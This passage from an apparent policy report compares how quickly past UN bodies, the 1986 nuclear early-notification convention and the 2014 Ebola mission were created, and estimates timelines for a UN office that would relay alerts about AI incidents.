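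## How long does a new UN body take to create, and what speeds it up?

The Secretary-General could order the New York watch centre to start relaying AI alerts within weeks, but governments may want a new body for this. Earlier bodies took between three weeks and about five years from first formal proposal to first result. In the slowest cases, governments spent most of that time arguing before they founded the body.

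### Six cases

| Body | First formal proposal | Founding decision | First staff or members | First real output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 8 December 1953, speech by US President Eisenhower | 23 October 1956, states approve the Statute | October 1957, first director general | 1958, first safety manual |
| UN Women | November 2006, report of a UN expert panel | 2 July 2010 | September 2010, first head | July 2011, first major report |
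| OPCW-UN mission in Syria | 14 September 2013, US-Russian plan | 27 September 2013 | 1 October 2013, team reaches Damascus | 6 October 2013, destruction begins |
| Office of Counter-Terrorism | 22 February 2017, Guterres's suggestion | 15 June 2017 | 21 June 2017, first head | 23 February 2018, coordination agreement |
| ODET | 22 September 2024, Global Digital Compact | December 2024 | 1 January 2025, staff of the envoy's office | Unclear; it continued the envoy's work |
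| The Panel | 22 September 2024, Global Digital Compact | 26 August 2025 | 12 February 2026 | 1 July 2026, preliminary report |

The next table gives the intervals, starting with the body that governments founded fastest.

| Body | Proposal to decision | Decision to first staff | First staff to first output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW-UN mission | 13 days | 4 days | 5 days | 22 days |
| ODET | 3 months | About a week | Unclear | Unclear |
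| Office of Counter-Terrorism | 4 months | 6 days | 8 months | 12 months |
| The Panel | 11 months | 5½ months | 4½ months | 21 months |
| IAEA | 34 months | 12 months | 3 to 14 months | 4 to 5 years |
| UN Women | 44 months | 2½ months | 10 months | 56 months |

The Syria mission started work much faster than the others. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Three and a half weeks later, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which already employed inspectors, approved the plan on 27 September, and the Security Council endorsed it the same day. Nine days later, inspectors were supervising the destruction of equipment. The joint mission did not formally exist until 16 October, after this work had begun.

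The Office of Counter-Terrorism shows how quickly the UN can reorganise existing bodies. In July 2016 the General Assembly asked for a review of the UN's counter-terrorism work. United Nations (2017), Secretary-General Guterres's report on that review, describes a task force that had grown from 22 organisations in 2005 to 38, and a training centre that had raised $132 million in five years, $110 million of it from Saudi Arabia. Guterres suggested putting both under a new office. Existing staff moved to the office with their budgets, according to UN News (2017). Its first head was appointed six days after the Assembly voted to create it, according to PeaceWomen's *UN Office of Counterterrorism*.

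UN Women also combined existing bodies, but governments took almost four years to agree on it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Consensus Text on System-Wide Coherence, Establishing Composite Entity* (2010) records one of the disputes, over who would supervise the new body. The European Union wanted to use part of an existing board, while developing countries wanted a new, independent one and got it. The Assembly merged four bodies and dissolved two of them. Egypt's minister, speaking for the developing countries, insisted that the four bodies' programmes and staff shouldn't suffer. Once governments agreed, the new body was due to open within six months.

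These six cases are limited evidence, partly because they are all successes. A failed proposal has no founding date to put in a table. The same 2017 report that led to the Office of Counter-Terrorism mentions a draft convention on international terrorism that governments had still not finished 21 years after India first proposed one. Including such failures would make treaties look much slower.

The starting dates are also debatable. Counting from the Assembly's request for a review would triple the wait for a decision on the Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) to more than eleven months. The first outputs also differ in difficulty, since it is easier to produce an agreement among UN departments than to destroy a chemical weapons plant. UNOCT's *About us* gives the date of that agreement, but the training centre had been running projects all along.

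The median time from proposal to decision is about seven and a half months, but this figure is very unreliable because the times range from two weeks to almost four years and one more case could change the median a lot. The time from decision to first staff is easier to compare across bodies, since both dates are usually clear.

### How governments negotiated the Panel

The Panel is the closest precedent for a new UN body on AI. Governments committed to it in the Compact in September 2024 but left its size, membership and tasks for later talks. In November the president of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead those talks, and they held the first meeting on 17 January 2025, according to *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). That was almost four months after governments had committed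 to the Panel.

The ambassadors took comments from outside groups in February and published a first full text, the "zero draft", in March. Five revisions followed. The fifth, dated 1 August, is not in the table.

| Text | Who would choose the experts | What governments would negotiate next |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20; the Assembly elects another 40 | Nothing |
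| Revision 1, 15 May | A separate committee appoints 40 | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Revision 2, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes 40; the Assembly appoints them | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Revision 3, 24 June | The same, with at most two per nationality | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Revision 4, 17 July | The same, with at most two per affiliation | A declaration |
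| Final text, 26 August | The same, with at most two per nationality or affiliation | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

Under the zero draft, 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General would control the Panel's work (CADE, *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, 2025). The other 40, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups, would only contribute. In its comments, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) favored the smaller committee because it could keep up with the technology, and asked for a clear statement that the Panel would do no new research. The final text does limit the Panel to existing research, though other delegations may have wanted that too.

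In May the ambassadors replaced the two committees with a single panel of 40 but added two other bodies, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). A 20-member committee would choose the experts, and a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary organ of the Assembly, would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. Three weeks later the ambassadors removed both bodies. They wrote in their covering letter (United Nations, 2025) that they had used member states' edits and "bridging proposals" to settle the disagreements. The new text was less detailed than the earlier ones, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

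Negotiators reached agreement mainly by making cuts. The June text of the UN General Assembly resolution dropped the word "timely", which both earlier drafts had used to describe the Panel's work. It also added the condition that the Secretariat support the Panel within existing resources. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), Global Partners Digital credited the May draft with important improvements but had serious concerns by mid-June about whether the Panel and the Dialogue would be effective.

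Delegations also narrowed the Panel's scope. One June revision of the UN General Assembly text mentioned the non-military domain in a description of the Compact, and a later one excluded military AI from the resolution. In July the ambassadors extended this limit to all work of the Panel and the Dialogue.

The hardest dispute was over whether governments would later negotiate a formal Assembly resolution on AI governance, a question largely separate from the Panel. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls the idea a contentious point in the talks. The ambassadors weakened it twice, first to a declaration and then to "common understandings", which the chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will try to reach through consultations.

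On 17 July, the ambassadors Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) thought the text was finished and sent a letter putting the fourth revision under a "silence procedure". Under this procedure, the text would be treated as agreed unless someone objected by 1 p.m. the next day. Someone presumably did, because *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a blog that copied the UN's list of documents, shows a fifth revision two weeks later.

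The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on the Panel without a vote on 26 August 2025. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown considerable flexibility, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. At the same meeting, the United States forced a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, but not on the Panel.

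Seven months of talks produced a compromise mandate workable for a panel that writes reports. A similar compromise for an alerting office could prevent its duty officer from sending any alert without permission.

### Choosing the members

Finding members took the next five and a half months. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, three months after the call closed, and it included two Americans, according to IISD.

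The United States had changed its approach by 12 February, when the Assembly met to appoint the Panel's members. The US representative asked for a recorded vote and objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", calling both the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

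The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that Russia, China and European countries all voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 members did not record a vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

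American opposition doesn't seem to have delayed the Panel. The vote came eight days after Guterres announced his list, and the preliminary report was ready in time for the first Dialogue. A majority in the Assembly can create a body over the objections of the United States, where several leading AI developers are based, but those developers might not contact it.

In 2023, the Advisory Body estimated that scientific assessment would take six to twelve months to set up. The Panel's first report came ten months after its founding resolution, within that estimate, but 21 months after the Compact, because governments first spent eleven months agreeing on the resolution. A promise to create a new UN office "within a year" is therefore unclear unless it states whether the year includes negotiating the resolution.

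### The fast treaty of 1986

Treaties usually take longer than resolutions, but the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents entered into force six months after the accident that prompted it.

| Date in 1986 | Step | Days since the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April | A reactor explodes at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine | 0 |
| 21 May | The IAEA's Board asks for a draft convention | 25 |
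| 21 July | Government experts start work in Vienna | 86 |
| 15 August | The experts agree on a text | 111 |
| 26 September | States adopt the convention | 153 |
| 27 October | The convention enters into force | 184 |

Experts from 62 states took part, and in the same four weeks they also wrote a second convention, on emergency assistance. They could draw on earlier work. In May 1984, experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, had met to advise neighbouring states on how to warn each other about a radioactive release. Their advice, IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), was voluntary. It recommended contact points that would answer at any hour and listed what a warning should contain.

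The convention reused much of the guidelines. They apply to a release that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance", a phrase that also appears in Article 1 of the convention. The list of details in Article 5, from the nature of the accident to weather data, closely follows the list in the guidelines. According to IAEA (1986), the Board asked the drafters to take the guidelines into account. The agency had been working on related model agreements for emergency assistance since the 1960s.

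The guidelines left open the biggest political question, whether states would have to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Iran and Sweden wanted this to be mandatory, and Italy wanted a wider duty to report serious releases, whether or not they crossed a border. In the summary record in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the American expert says that until the day before, he had been instructed to oppose even an implied reference to weapons. He then accepted Article 3, the clause on voluntary reporting. China, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom also indicated that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

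Several countries accepted the result with regret. Sweden agreed "only with the greatest reluctance", and Italy reserved its position until September. France would have preferred to cover every accident, and added that it believed a state could still withhold information to protect national security. An AI convention negotiated this quickly would probably contain a similar gap for military systems, and governments would have to decide whether to accept that gap in exchange for a quick treaty.

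Article 12 of the convention also helped, because it required only three states to agree to be bound before the convention entered into force, and a state could agree by signing alone. The IAEA's Statute needed eighteen ratifications and took nine months to enter into force after states approved it.

A treaty that needs few states to enter into force can become law quickly but still have few members. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident needed only three. The United States signed it on the first day but was not bound until 1988, and many countries have still not joined. An AI convention that began with three states might be in force for years without covering any large developer.

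### What explains the speed?

People who want a new body quickly usually cite one of six factors as speeding up its creation. The table compares each claim with the cases and the 1986 convention.

| Claimed cause | Cases in favour | Cases against |
|---|---|---|
| A shock | Syria mission; 1986 convention | The Office of Counter-Terrorism and ODET were fairly quick without a single triggering event |
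| A ready draft | 1986 convention | IAEA, whose draft Statute needed another 14 months; the Panel, whose first draft changed almost completely |
| An existing host | Syria mission; 1986 convention; Office of Counter-Terrorism; ODET | UN Women, before the founding decision |
| No new money | Office of Counter-Terrorism | ODET, which got money within three months; the Panel, which took eleven months without any |
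| Agreement among major powers | Syria mission; 1986 convention; IAEA, which was slow during the Cold War | The Panel's members, appointed despite American opposition |
| A temporary mandate | Syria mission | The Office of Counter-Terrorism and ODET, both quick and neither temporary |

Using an existing host is the best-supported way to speed up creation, although it mainly shortens the time after governments have decided. The Syria mission, the Office of Counter-Terrorism and ODET all had people at work, or a head in post, within about a week because they used existing staff. UN Women took ten weeks to find a head. The Panel and the IAEA had no staff to inherit and took between five months and a year.

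Combining the watch centres of several agencies into an alerting office is riskier than adding the task to one existing centre. Each of the bodies merged into UN Women had its own staff and supporters who worried about the change. Using a single centre would avoid this problem, while a merger could lead to another four-year argument.

A shock gets governments' attention, but they also need a specific proposal to act on. Guterres called for a framework four months after the Hugging Face breach became public and two months after the Medicare one, but he was calling for negotiations on AI risk in general. After Chernobyl, the IAEA's Board ordered a draft on one specific subject within 25 days. The comparison is a little unfair, since Chernobyl spread radiation across Europe and killed people, while the two AI incidents did neither. It still suggests that bad news alone won't create an alerting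 function.

A draft saves time once the people who have to approve it have already argued over it. The 1986 experts could write a treaty after Chernobyl because the technical questions had mostly been answered before the accident. The Panel's zero draft didn't help in the same way, since it was the organisers' first guess at a compromise and governments disagreed with its central idea.

A proposal that asks for a modest amount of new money may do almost as well as one that asks for none. ODET got money, although much less than Guterres had requested. An alerting office needs at least enough to pay overnight staff.

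Agreement among the major powers matters most when they hold a veto or when a treaty would be pointless without them. Russia could have vetoed the Security Council's decision on Syria, as it had vetoed earlier resolutions on the war. Eight countries circulated a draft IAEA Statute in 1955, but the Soviet Union joined the negotiating group only later. In the General Assembly, where decisions need a majority, a major power can lose a vote without stopping the work.

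There is too little evidence to say whether a temporary mandate speeds up the creation of a UN body. The Syria mission and UNMEER, the 2014 Ebola mission, both had temporary mandates and closed after a year. But both also followed a shock, so we can't tell whether the mandate or the shock made the difference. A temporary mandate probably makes it easier for a doubtful government to agree. However, an alerting office has to be running before an emergency, and if its mandate expired after a quiet year, it would close before it was needed.

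### Estimates for an AI alerting office

The estimates below cover the time from a first formal proposal to the day the host could send its first alert. They are judgements based on the cases above, and the longer ones are little better than guesses.

| Form | Estimate | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| New task for an existing Secretariat watch centre | 1 to 3 months | The Secretary-General signs the instructions; no new posts; outside experts agree to be on call |
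| New Secretariat office | 6 to 15 months | The Assembly approves posts in its next budget; some staff transfer from elsewhere; hiring and training take 3 to 4 months |
| Subsidiary organ of the Assembly | 12 to 24 months | Talks last about as long as they did for the Panel; no worldwide call for applicants; the Assembly also approves money |
| Existing specialized agency takes on the task | 1 to 4 years | The agency's members agree; for ITU, a trial through the Council in 2027 or a full mandate in 2030 |
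| New specialized agency or related organization | 4 to 7 years, if it succeeds | States negotiate a treaty and enough of them ratify it; nobody insists on solving AI governance as a whole first |
| Convention requiring states to notify an existing host | 6 months to 5 years, if it succeeds | The short end needs a shock, a text that experts have already discussed and a low threshold for entry into force |

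The time needed to create a Secretariat office varies widely, mainly because the Assembly normally adopts the UN's budget in late December. ODET's supporters submitted their request in the autumn and had an answer in three months, but a Secretary-General who proposed an office in January might wait most of the year. Guterres's successor could start with borrowed staff and ask for permanent posts later.

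A subsidiary organ could be created in less than twelve months if governments moved an existing team into it, as they did with the Office of Counter-Terrorism. It could also take longer than the Panel did, because governments may be more careful about an office that can send alerts about their own companies than they were about a group of scientists, and the United States criticized even the Panel in 2026.

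The review of the Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027 is an obvious place to propose such an organ. If governments agreed that month and then moved at the Panel's pace, they would adopt the founding resolution in August 2028 and have people in post in February 2029.

Some of this waiting is avoidable. With only 19 countries and no treaty, the 1984 group wrote the advice that later became the core of the nuclear convention. A similar group on AI could meet in 2027 and agree on what counts as a reportable incident, what the first notice should contain, and whom to contact in each country. Military systems deserve particular attention because they held up the experts in Vienna until the last days of their talks. If the next emergency comes before governments have created an office, they would have the group's text to adopt.

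## What does the 2014 Ebola mission show about building a UN crisis body in days?

In September 2014 the UN approved its first emergency health mission, the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), two days after the formal proposal. This suggests that governments can create a crisis body within days if they are frightened enough. But the outbreak had become known about six months before they voted.

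### Six months, then two days

| Date | Event | Days since WHO's emergency declaration |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Guinea reports Ebola, which had been spreading since December | About five months before |
| 8 August | WHO declares an international emergency | 0 |
| 12 August | Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appoints David Nabarro as Ebola coordinator | 4 |
| 29 August | The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone ask the UN to coordinate international help | 21 |
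| 8 September | Ban activates the UN's emergency response mechanism and names Anthony Banbury as crisis manager | 31 |
| 17 September | Ban proposes UNMEER | 40 |
| 18 September | The Security Council adopts resolution 2177, calling the outbreak a threat to international peace and security | 41 |
| 19 September | The General Assembly adopts resolution 69/1, welcoming the mission | 42 |
| 14 October | UNMEER has 84 international staff in the region | 67 |
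| 31 July 2015 | UNMEER closes | 357 |

The longest delay came before anyone had proposed a mission. Ashish Jha, whose institute at Harvard helped convene an independent panel on the epidemic, said people at WHO knew by spring that the outbreak was getting out of control. He considered WHO's delay in sounding the alarm the worst failure, according to Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015).

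WHO appointed six outside experts to review its response to Ebola. In May 2015 they still couldn't explain why warnings between May and July 2014 had not led to an adequate response, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). In their final report, WHO's *Report of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (2015), they called the delays in declaring an emergency "significant and unjustifiable".

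Both groups blamed WHO for not acting on what it knew. The WHO experts also criticised governments for travel restrictions that went beyond WHO's advice and damaged the affected countries' economies. Officials have a reason to delay a declaration if they expect it to cause that kind of damage. An AI host that sent its first alert privately would have less reason to hesitate.

Known and suspected Ebola cases rose from 528 to 5,335 between 18 June and 14 September 2014, according to *The Mission to Stop Ebola* (Lupel and Snyder, 2017), a study for the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank. By September cases were doubling about every three weeks, so even a short delay in the response meant many more infections.

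After the declaration, UN agencies spent more time disagreeing about what kind of crisis it was. WHO saw mainly a health emergency and wanted help with logistics, while other agencies saw a much wider crisis but lacked the medical expertise to lead. In August a committee of the main humanitarian organisations left WHO in charge and never gave Ebola the committee's highest emergency rating. An incident involving AI agents in hospitals and phone networks could cause a similar dispute among WHO, ITU and ODET, so governments should decide in advance who leads the first response.

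### How the UN moved so fast

Ban asked the Assembly for very little. In *Identical letters dated 17 September 2014 from the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 2014), he wrote that he had decided to establish the mission, with a headquarters in the region, an office in each of the three affected countries and a head who reported to him. He had already consulted the heads of the UN agencies, and the affected countries had asked for help.

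The Assembly's president sent members a draft resolution on 18 September (UN General Assembly letter, 2014), and they adopted it unanimously the next day. Resolution 69/1, *Measures to contain and combat the recent Ebola outbreak in West Africa* (UN General Assembly, 2014), welcomed Ban's intention to create the mission and asked him to report on the details later. Members did not have to negotiate a mandate line by line, as they later did for the AI Panel. Ban gave them no cost estimate before they voted.

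Ban started with $2 million from an allowance for unforeseen expenses. That amount would pay for the five-person alert desk discussed earlier for about two years, but a permanent desk would not be an unforeseen expense. He then asked for permission to commit up to $49.9 million by the end of the year, and the Assembly's budget advisers agreed on 30 September. According to the United Nations (2014) report on the request, the Secretariat had been too rushed to analyse the costs thoroughly, and the advisers wanted a detailed budget in November. They added that their approval set no precedent for other missions.

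Member states approved the money in committee in early October. Only about $5.7 million was for staff, and the rest was for aircraft, vehicles, medical supplies and other running costs. Because the money came from the UN's regular budget, the mission could start buying equipment without waiting for donors.

By the time the committee voted, more than 50 staff were already working in West Africa, according to a United Nations press release. UNMEER had borrowed people, vehicles and aircraft from elsewhere in the UN, including the peacekeeping mission in Liberia. Its planners came largely from the departments that run peacekeeping. It also obtained ten exceptions to the usual administrative rules, which made it easier to hire people, buy equipment and later give it away.

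Specialists were much harder to find. The Secretariat's lists of available staff did not include enough epidemiologists, and UN agencies that had them worked under different employment rules. Nobody had agreed beforehand on how to lend staff between these organizations. Many people were also reluctant to go because the UN could not guarantee that another country would treat them if they caught Ebola. Ban had planned 283 positions, including those in New York, but UNMEER had only 211 people in the region at the end of December. The mission took six to eight weeks to become fully operational.

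An AI office would probably have the same trouble finding engineers. The engineers would not need medical evacuation, but their employers would want to know who is liable if they damage a hospital's computers. The host should settle that before it needs the engineers.

### Isolation and burials

UNMEER's main targets were to isolate and treat 70% of people with Ebola, and to safely bury 70% of those who died, by 1 December. The goal for both was 100% by 1 January 2015. Safe burials mattered because people were catching the disease from the bodies of relatives.

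The December results below are from UNMEER's *UN employs 'district-by-district' approach in fight against Ebola* (2014). The January results are from the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 January 2015 from the Secretary-General* (2015), which also lists the districts that missed the December target.

| Target | Guinea | Liberia | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of patients isolated and treated by 1 December | Met | Met | Missed in four districts, including the capital |
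| 70% of burials safe by 1 December | Met | Met | Met |
| 100% of patients isolated and treated by 1 January | Not fully met; 1.9 beds per patient | Not fully met; 13.9 beds per patient | Not fully met; 3.6 beds per patient |
| 100% of burials safe by 1 January | 88% of reported bodies collected within a day | About 95% | About 95% |

The figures for December are doubtful. Days before the deadline, WHO estimated that Liberia was isolating only 23% of cases and Sierra Leone 40%, but warned that the data were unreliable (The Japan Times, 2014). It revised its conclusion after more analysis (Bioscience Technology, 2014). The burial figures are also too favourable, because they count only reported deaths and some families buried relatives in secret.

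Averages can hide a shortage, as the January bed numbers show. Liberia had almost fourteen beds for each patient, and nearly nine in ten of its treatment beds were empty. Parts of the region still had too few because the disease moved faster than the UN could build treatment centres. A host could make the same mistake if it reported only how many of the twelve governments in the test case had acknowledged an alert, because a government that hadn't might be the one whose hospitals were failing.

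Even where the mission met its targets, it is hard to tell how much it contributed. Liberia's weekly cases fell from more than 450 in mid-September to 31 at the end of December. The decline began in mid-November, about when UNMEER became fully operational, so most of the credit probably belongs to earlier work by Liberians, aid groups and foreign governments. Ban wrote that progress was "in great measure" due to communities that had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead.

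UNMEER's contribution is easier to see in Sierra Leone. In December it helped the government intensify the Ebola response in and around the capital, and flew in a laboratory from Liberia to support this work. The number of beds in the country almost doubled that month. An organisation covering only one country could not have moved equipment across the border so easily.

### Did it help or duplicate?

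UNMEER took over the lead on coordination from WHO, which kept the lead on medical questions. The UN already had an Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), which organises relief after wars and disasters. Reviewers disagree about whether Ban should have used OCHA instead of creating UNMEER.

The UN's lessons-learned review, published under Ban's name (United Nations, 2016), drew on 175 interviews and three round tables. It broadly defended the idea of the mission but not the way the UN carried it out. Respondents valued the senior crisis managers in each country, who could speak to a president on behalf of the whole UN, and the agencies wanted to keep them after UNMEER closed. But UNMEER was much less useful in the districts, where some of its coordinators lacked experience. It also took over work that other agencies did better, such as managing information, and its headquarters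 in Ghana was too large and too far from the epidemic.

Lupel and Snyder reach similar conclusions, as might be expected, since their institute helped the UN with its review. They argue that the mission's launch was one of its most important contributions because it helped turn fear into money and volunteers. Donors had delivered $155 million for Ebola by September 2014. By January 2015, funding had reached $5.1 billion, of which donors had paid out about half. Some of that money would surely have come anyway, as the epidemic was on the news every night and the Security Council had just called it a threat to peace.

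The panel from Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine was more critical, writing in *The Lancet* that UNMEER had bypassed OCHA and made it less clear who was responsible for what. Researchers at the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, thought that declaring a top-level humanitarian emergency early could have given the UN's country teams more leadership. In March 2015 the president of Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that had done much of the early work, still misunderstood UNMEER's role, believing that it was supposed to coordinate charities rather than the UN.

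The humanitarian system was designed for disasters such as famines and earthquakes, and some people doubted that it could give firm enough direction in an epidemic. Lupel and Snyder draw this case against relying on OCHA from *Protecting humanity from future health crises* (2016), the report of a United Nations high-level panel that Ban had set up.

Nobody can settle this dispute, because the UN never tried the humanitarian system at full strength. The two sides are closer on the practical lesson. Even the UN's own review concluded that a new leader should use OCHA's tools, and that partners lost time learning new procedures mid-crisis. This supports reusing existing contact points and duty desks for AI alerts. UN auditors rated the results of their audit "partially satisfactory" in OIOS's *Audit of the United Nations Mission for Ebola Emergency Response* (2015).

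Lupel and Snyder also considered whether UNOCC, the UN's crisis centre in New York, could have led the Ebola response. They thought it could have in principle, but it had opened only the year before and lacked the staff and authority. UNOCC could still be an option for passing on AI alerts, because that takes far fewer people than running treatment centres in three countries. But its lack of staff and authority in 2014 is a good reason not to ask it to manage the response to an AI crisis as well.

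### The Emergency Platform

After Covid-19, Guterres tried to prepare the UN's crisis arrangements in advance. In 2021 he proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of agreed procedures for bringing governments, UN agencies, banks, companies and experts together in a global crisis. It would include regular exercises, named contacts and arrangements for extra staff, but would not be a permanent body. Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, traces how the proposal changed.

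The platform was for "complex global shocks", sudden events that harm a large share of the world's population and spread across sectors. Covid-19 and the rise in food and energy prices in 2022 were the main examples. The list of possible future shocks included disruption in cyberspace, so a large enough AI emergency could have qualified.

Most states liked the general idea, but several objections came up:

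- Some developing countries feared that a platform could violate sovereignty, and wanted affected states to have a say.
- Others suspected that a crisis would count as global only when it hurt rich countries.
- Critics pointed out that UN agencies already coordinate emergency work, and that the Secretary-General can already call people together.
- A platform without new money might change little.
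- An emergency might never officially end unless the rules said how to close it.

Successive texts gave the Secretary-General less to do.

| Text | How a platform would start |
|---|---|
| First proposal, September 2021 | Automatically, in a crisis of sufficient scale |
| Guterres's policy brief, March 2023 | The Secretary-General decides after consulting UN leaders, affected governments and regional bodies |
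| Draft Pact, May 2024 | The Secretary-General convenes platforms and develops procedures for them in consultation with states |
| Draft Pact, July 2024 | The Secretary-General develops the procedures, including criteria for starting and ending a platform; responses respect "national ownership and consent" |
| Pact for the Future, September 2024 | No platform; the Secretary-General considers ways to strengthen the UN's response within existing authority |

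Governments adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement, alongside the Global Digital Compact. In the Pact, they recognised that the world needs a better response to such shocks and that the Secretary-General has a role in convening states, but they did not agree in advance to an emergency procedure.

An automatic trigger would have been the most useful part for AI, but its threshold was far too high for alerts. The test case begins in twelve countries, about 6% of the UN's members, and nobody knows yet how many people it will affect. A host that waited for proof of a global shock would issue no warning during the hours when one could still prevent it. Even the 2023 version required consultations that would take too long before a first alert, though they might be reasonable before a summit.

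The sovereignty objection is weaker for alerts, because telling a government that agents are in its hospitals does not send anyone across its borders. The suspicion about rich countries deserves more attention, because an attack that shut down every hospital in a small state might never reach a threshold based on total economic damage. A threshold based on severe harm to any country, with signs that the incident could spread to others, would be fairer.

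Governments also left the Secretary-General's existing powers alone, so relaying AI alerts through UNOCC would not depend on reviving the platform.

### An AI emergency at the speed of 2014

UNMEER was meant to run the Ebola response, not to raise the alarm. WHO had already declared an emergency, and the outbreak was widely known. In his proposal for the mission, Ban acknowledged that the UN still had to find out whether it needed better ways to identify outbreaks early, and how to turn early information into quicker action.

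If the UN began building a body only after the test case started, and moved at its 2014 pace, the body would be ready too late to send any alert. Eleven days passed between Ban's appointment of a crisis manager and the Assembly's vote, so at day 7 officials would still be drafting the proposal. Approving the proposal alone took two days, and the host should have pressed every government for an answer within 24 hours.

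The 2014 approach would be better suited to the weeks after an AI incident. If AI agents had damaged hospitals and power grids in many countries, the Secretary-General could propose a temporary mission to help with repairs and ask the Assembly to fill in the details later. The mission could use the administrative exceptions that the UN began preparing after Ebola, which take effect once the UN certifies a crisis. It should also have senior crisis managers, as UNMEER did, because a country with no AI agency would need one person who could bring its ministries and the UN agencies together.

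An AI crisis mission would have less to borrow, however. UNMEER could take trucks and helicopters from nearby peacekeepers, but the UN has no similar reserve of engineers who can rebuild a hospital's computer network. Most of them work for companies and national cyber agencies. The UN would have to arrange to borrow engineers from both before an emergency, and those arrangements would be useful even if it never created a mission.

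The politics of an AI mission could also be harder. No company had caused the Ebola outbreak, and no major power opposed UNMEER. If an AI mission's first task were to respond to harm caused by an American or Chinese developer, that developer's government might want a say in what the mission investigated and published.

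## What does universal membership add if leading AI states resist a UN role?

The UN's main advantage over a smaller group is that nearly every country belongs to it. But a host can only pass on information it receives, and most of the companies likely to have something to report are American. The US government rejected global governance of AI at the UN in both 2025 and 2026.

Supporters of a universal host tend to treat three claims as one. They expect it to warn every country in danger, to seem fair to countries with no large AI developers, and to give rivals such as the United States and China a shared channel. These claims need to be tested separately because each depends on a different part of the chain from detection to response.

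### Warning every country in danger

Universal membership helps most when the host relays an alert. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami shows what can go wrong when a warning centre detects a hazard but has an incomplete contact list. On 26 December, an American centre in Hawaii registered a huge earthquake off Sumatra and, about 15 minutes later, sent a bulletin to the countries around the Pacific that belonged to its warning system. The Indian Ocean had no such system, and more than 220,000 people died, tens of thousands of them in places that the waves took about two hours to reach. A complete contact list would not have saved them all, because the region also had few instruments to confirm the wave and few ways to evacuate beaches.

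If the twelve countries in the test case were drawn at random from the UN's members, a club of eighteen countries would include about one of them on average. But intrusions are not random, and rich countries have more computer systems to break into, so a club of rich countries would probably include more of the twelve.

Universal membership mainly gives the host standing to ask every government for a contact point and to test it in advance, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will respond to an alert. A club of states could warn non-members too, much as the IAEA must under the 1986 nuclear convention. It could also ask them for contact points, but a ministry has less reason to answer test messages from a group it never joined.

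Wide membership may also bring in incident notices, because the next incident might not begin at a large developer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. A few dozen training examples can remove such a model's safeguards in minutes. If agents running on a modified model broke into a hospital, the original developer would have no logs of what they did. The hospital, which could be in any country, would probably have to give the first notice.

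### Seeming fair

A government also has to believe the alert. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council in September 2026 against forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Chinese officials would probably distrust an alert from a club of American allies, especially if it concerned a Chinese developer.

Universal membership hardly matters for many alerts. National cyber teams in other countries act on American advisories about software flaws without asking whether the United States has a UN mandate, because they can check the flaws themselves. They could do the same with a list of the traces that AI agents leave. The sender's fairness matters more when recipients can't check the alert or when acting on it is disruptive. A health minister who has to disconnect every hospital in the country will want to know who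 is asking and whether the sender has a grudge against the company involved.

The UN does not seem fair to everyone. In Barbados, Guterres said that the institutions of global governance still matched the world of 1945, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). But the UN probably still seems fairer to most governments than a group chosen by its own members.

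### One channel for rivals

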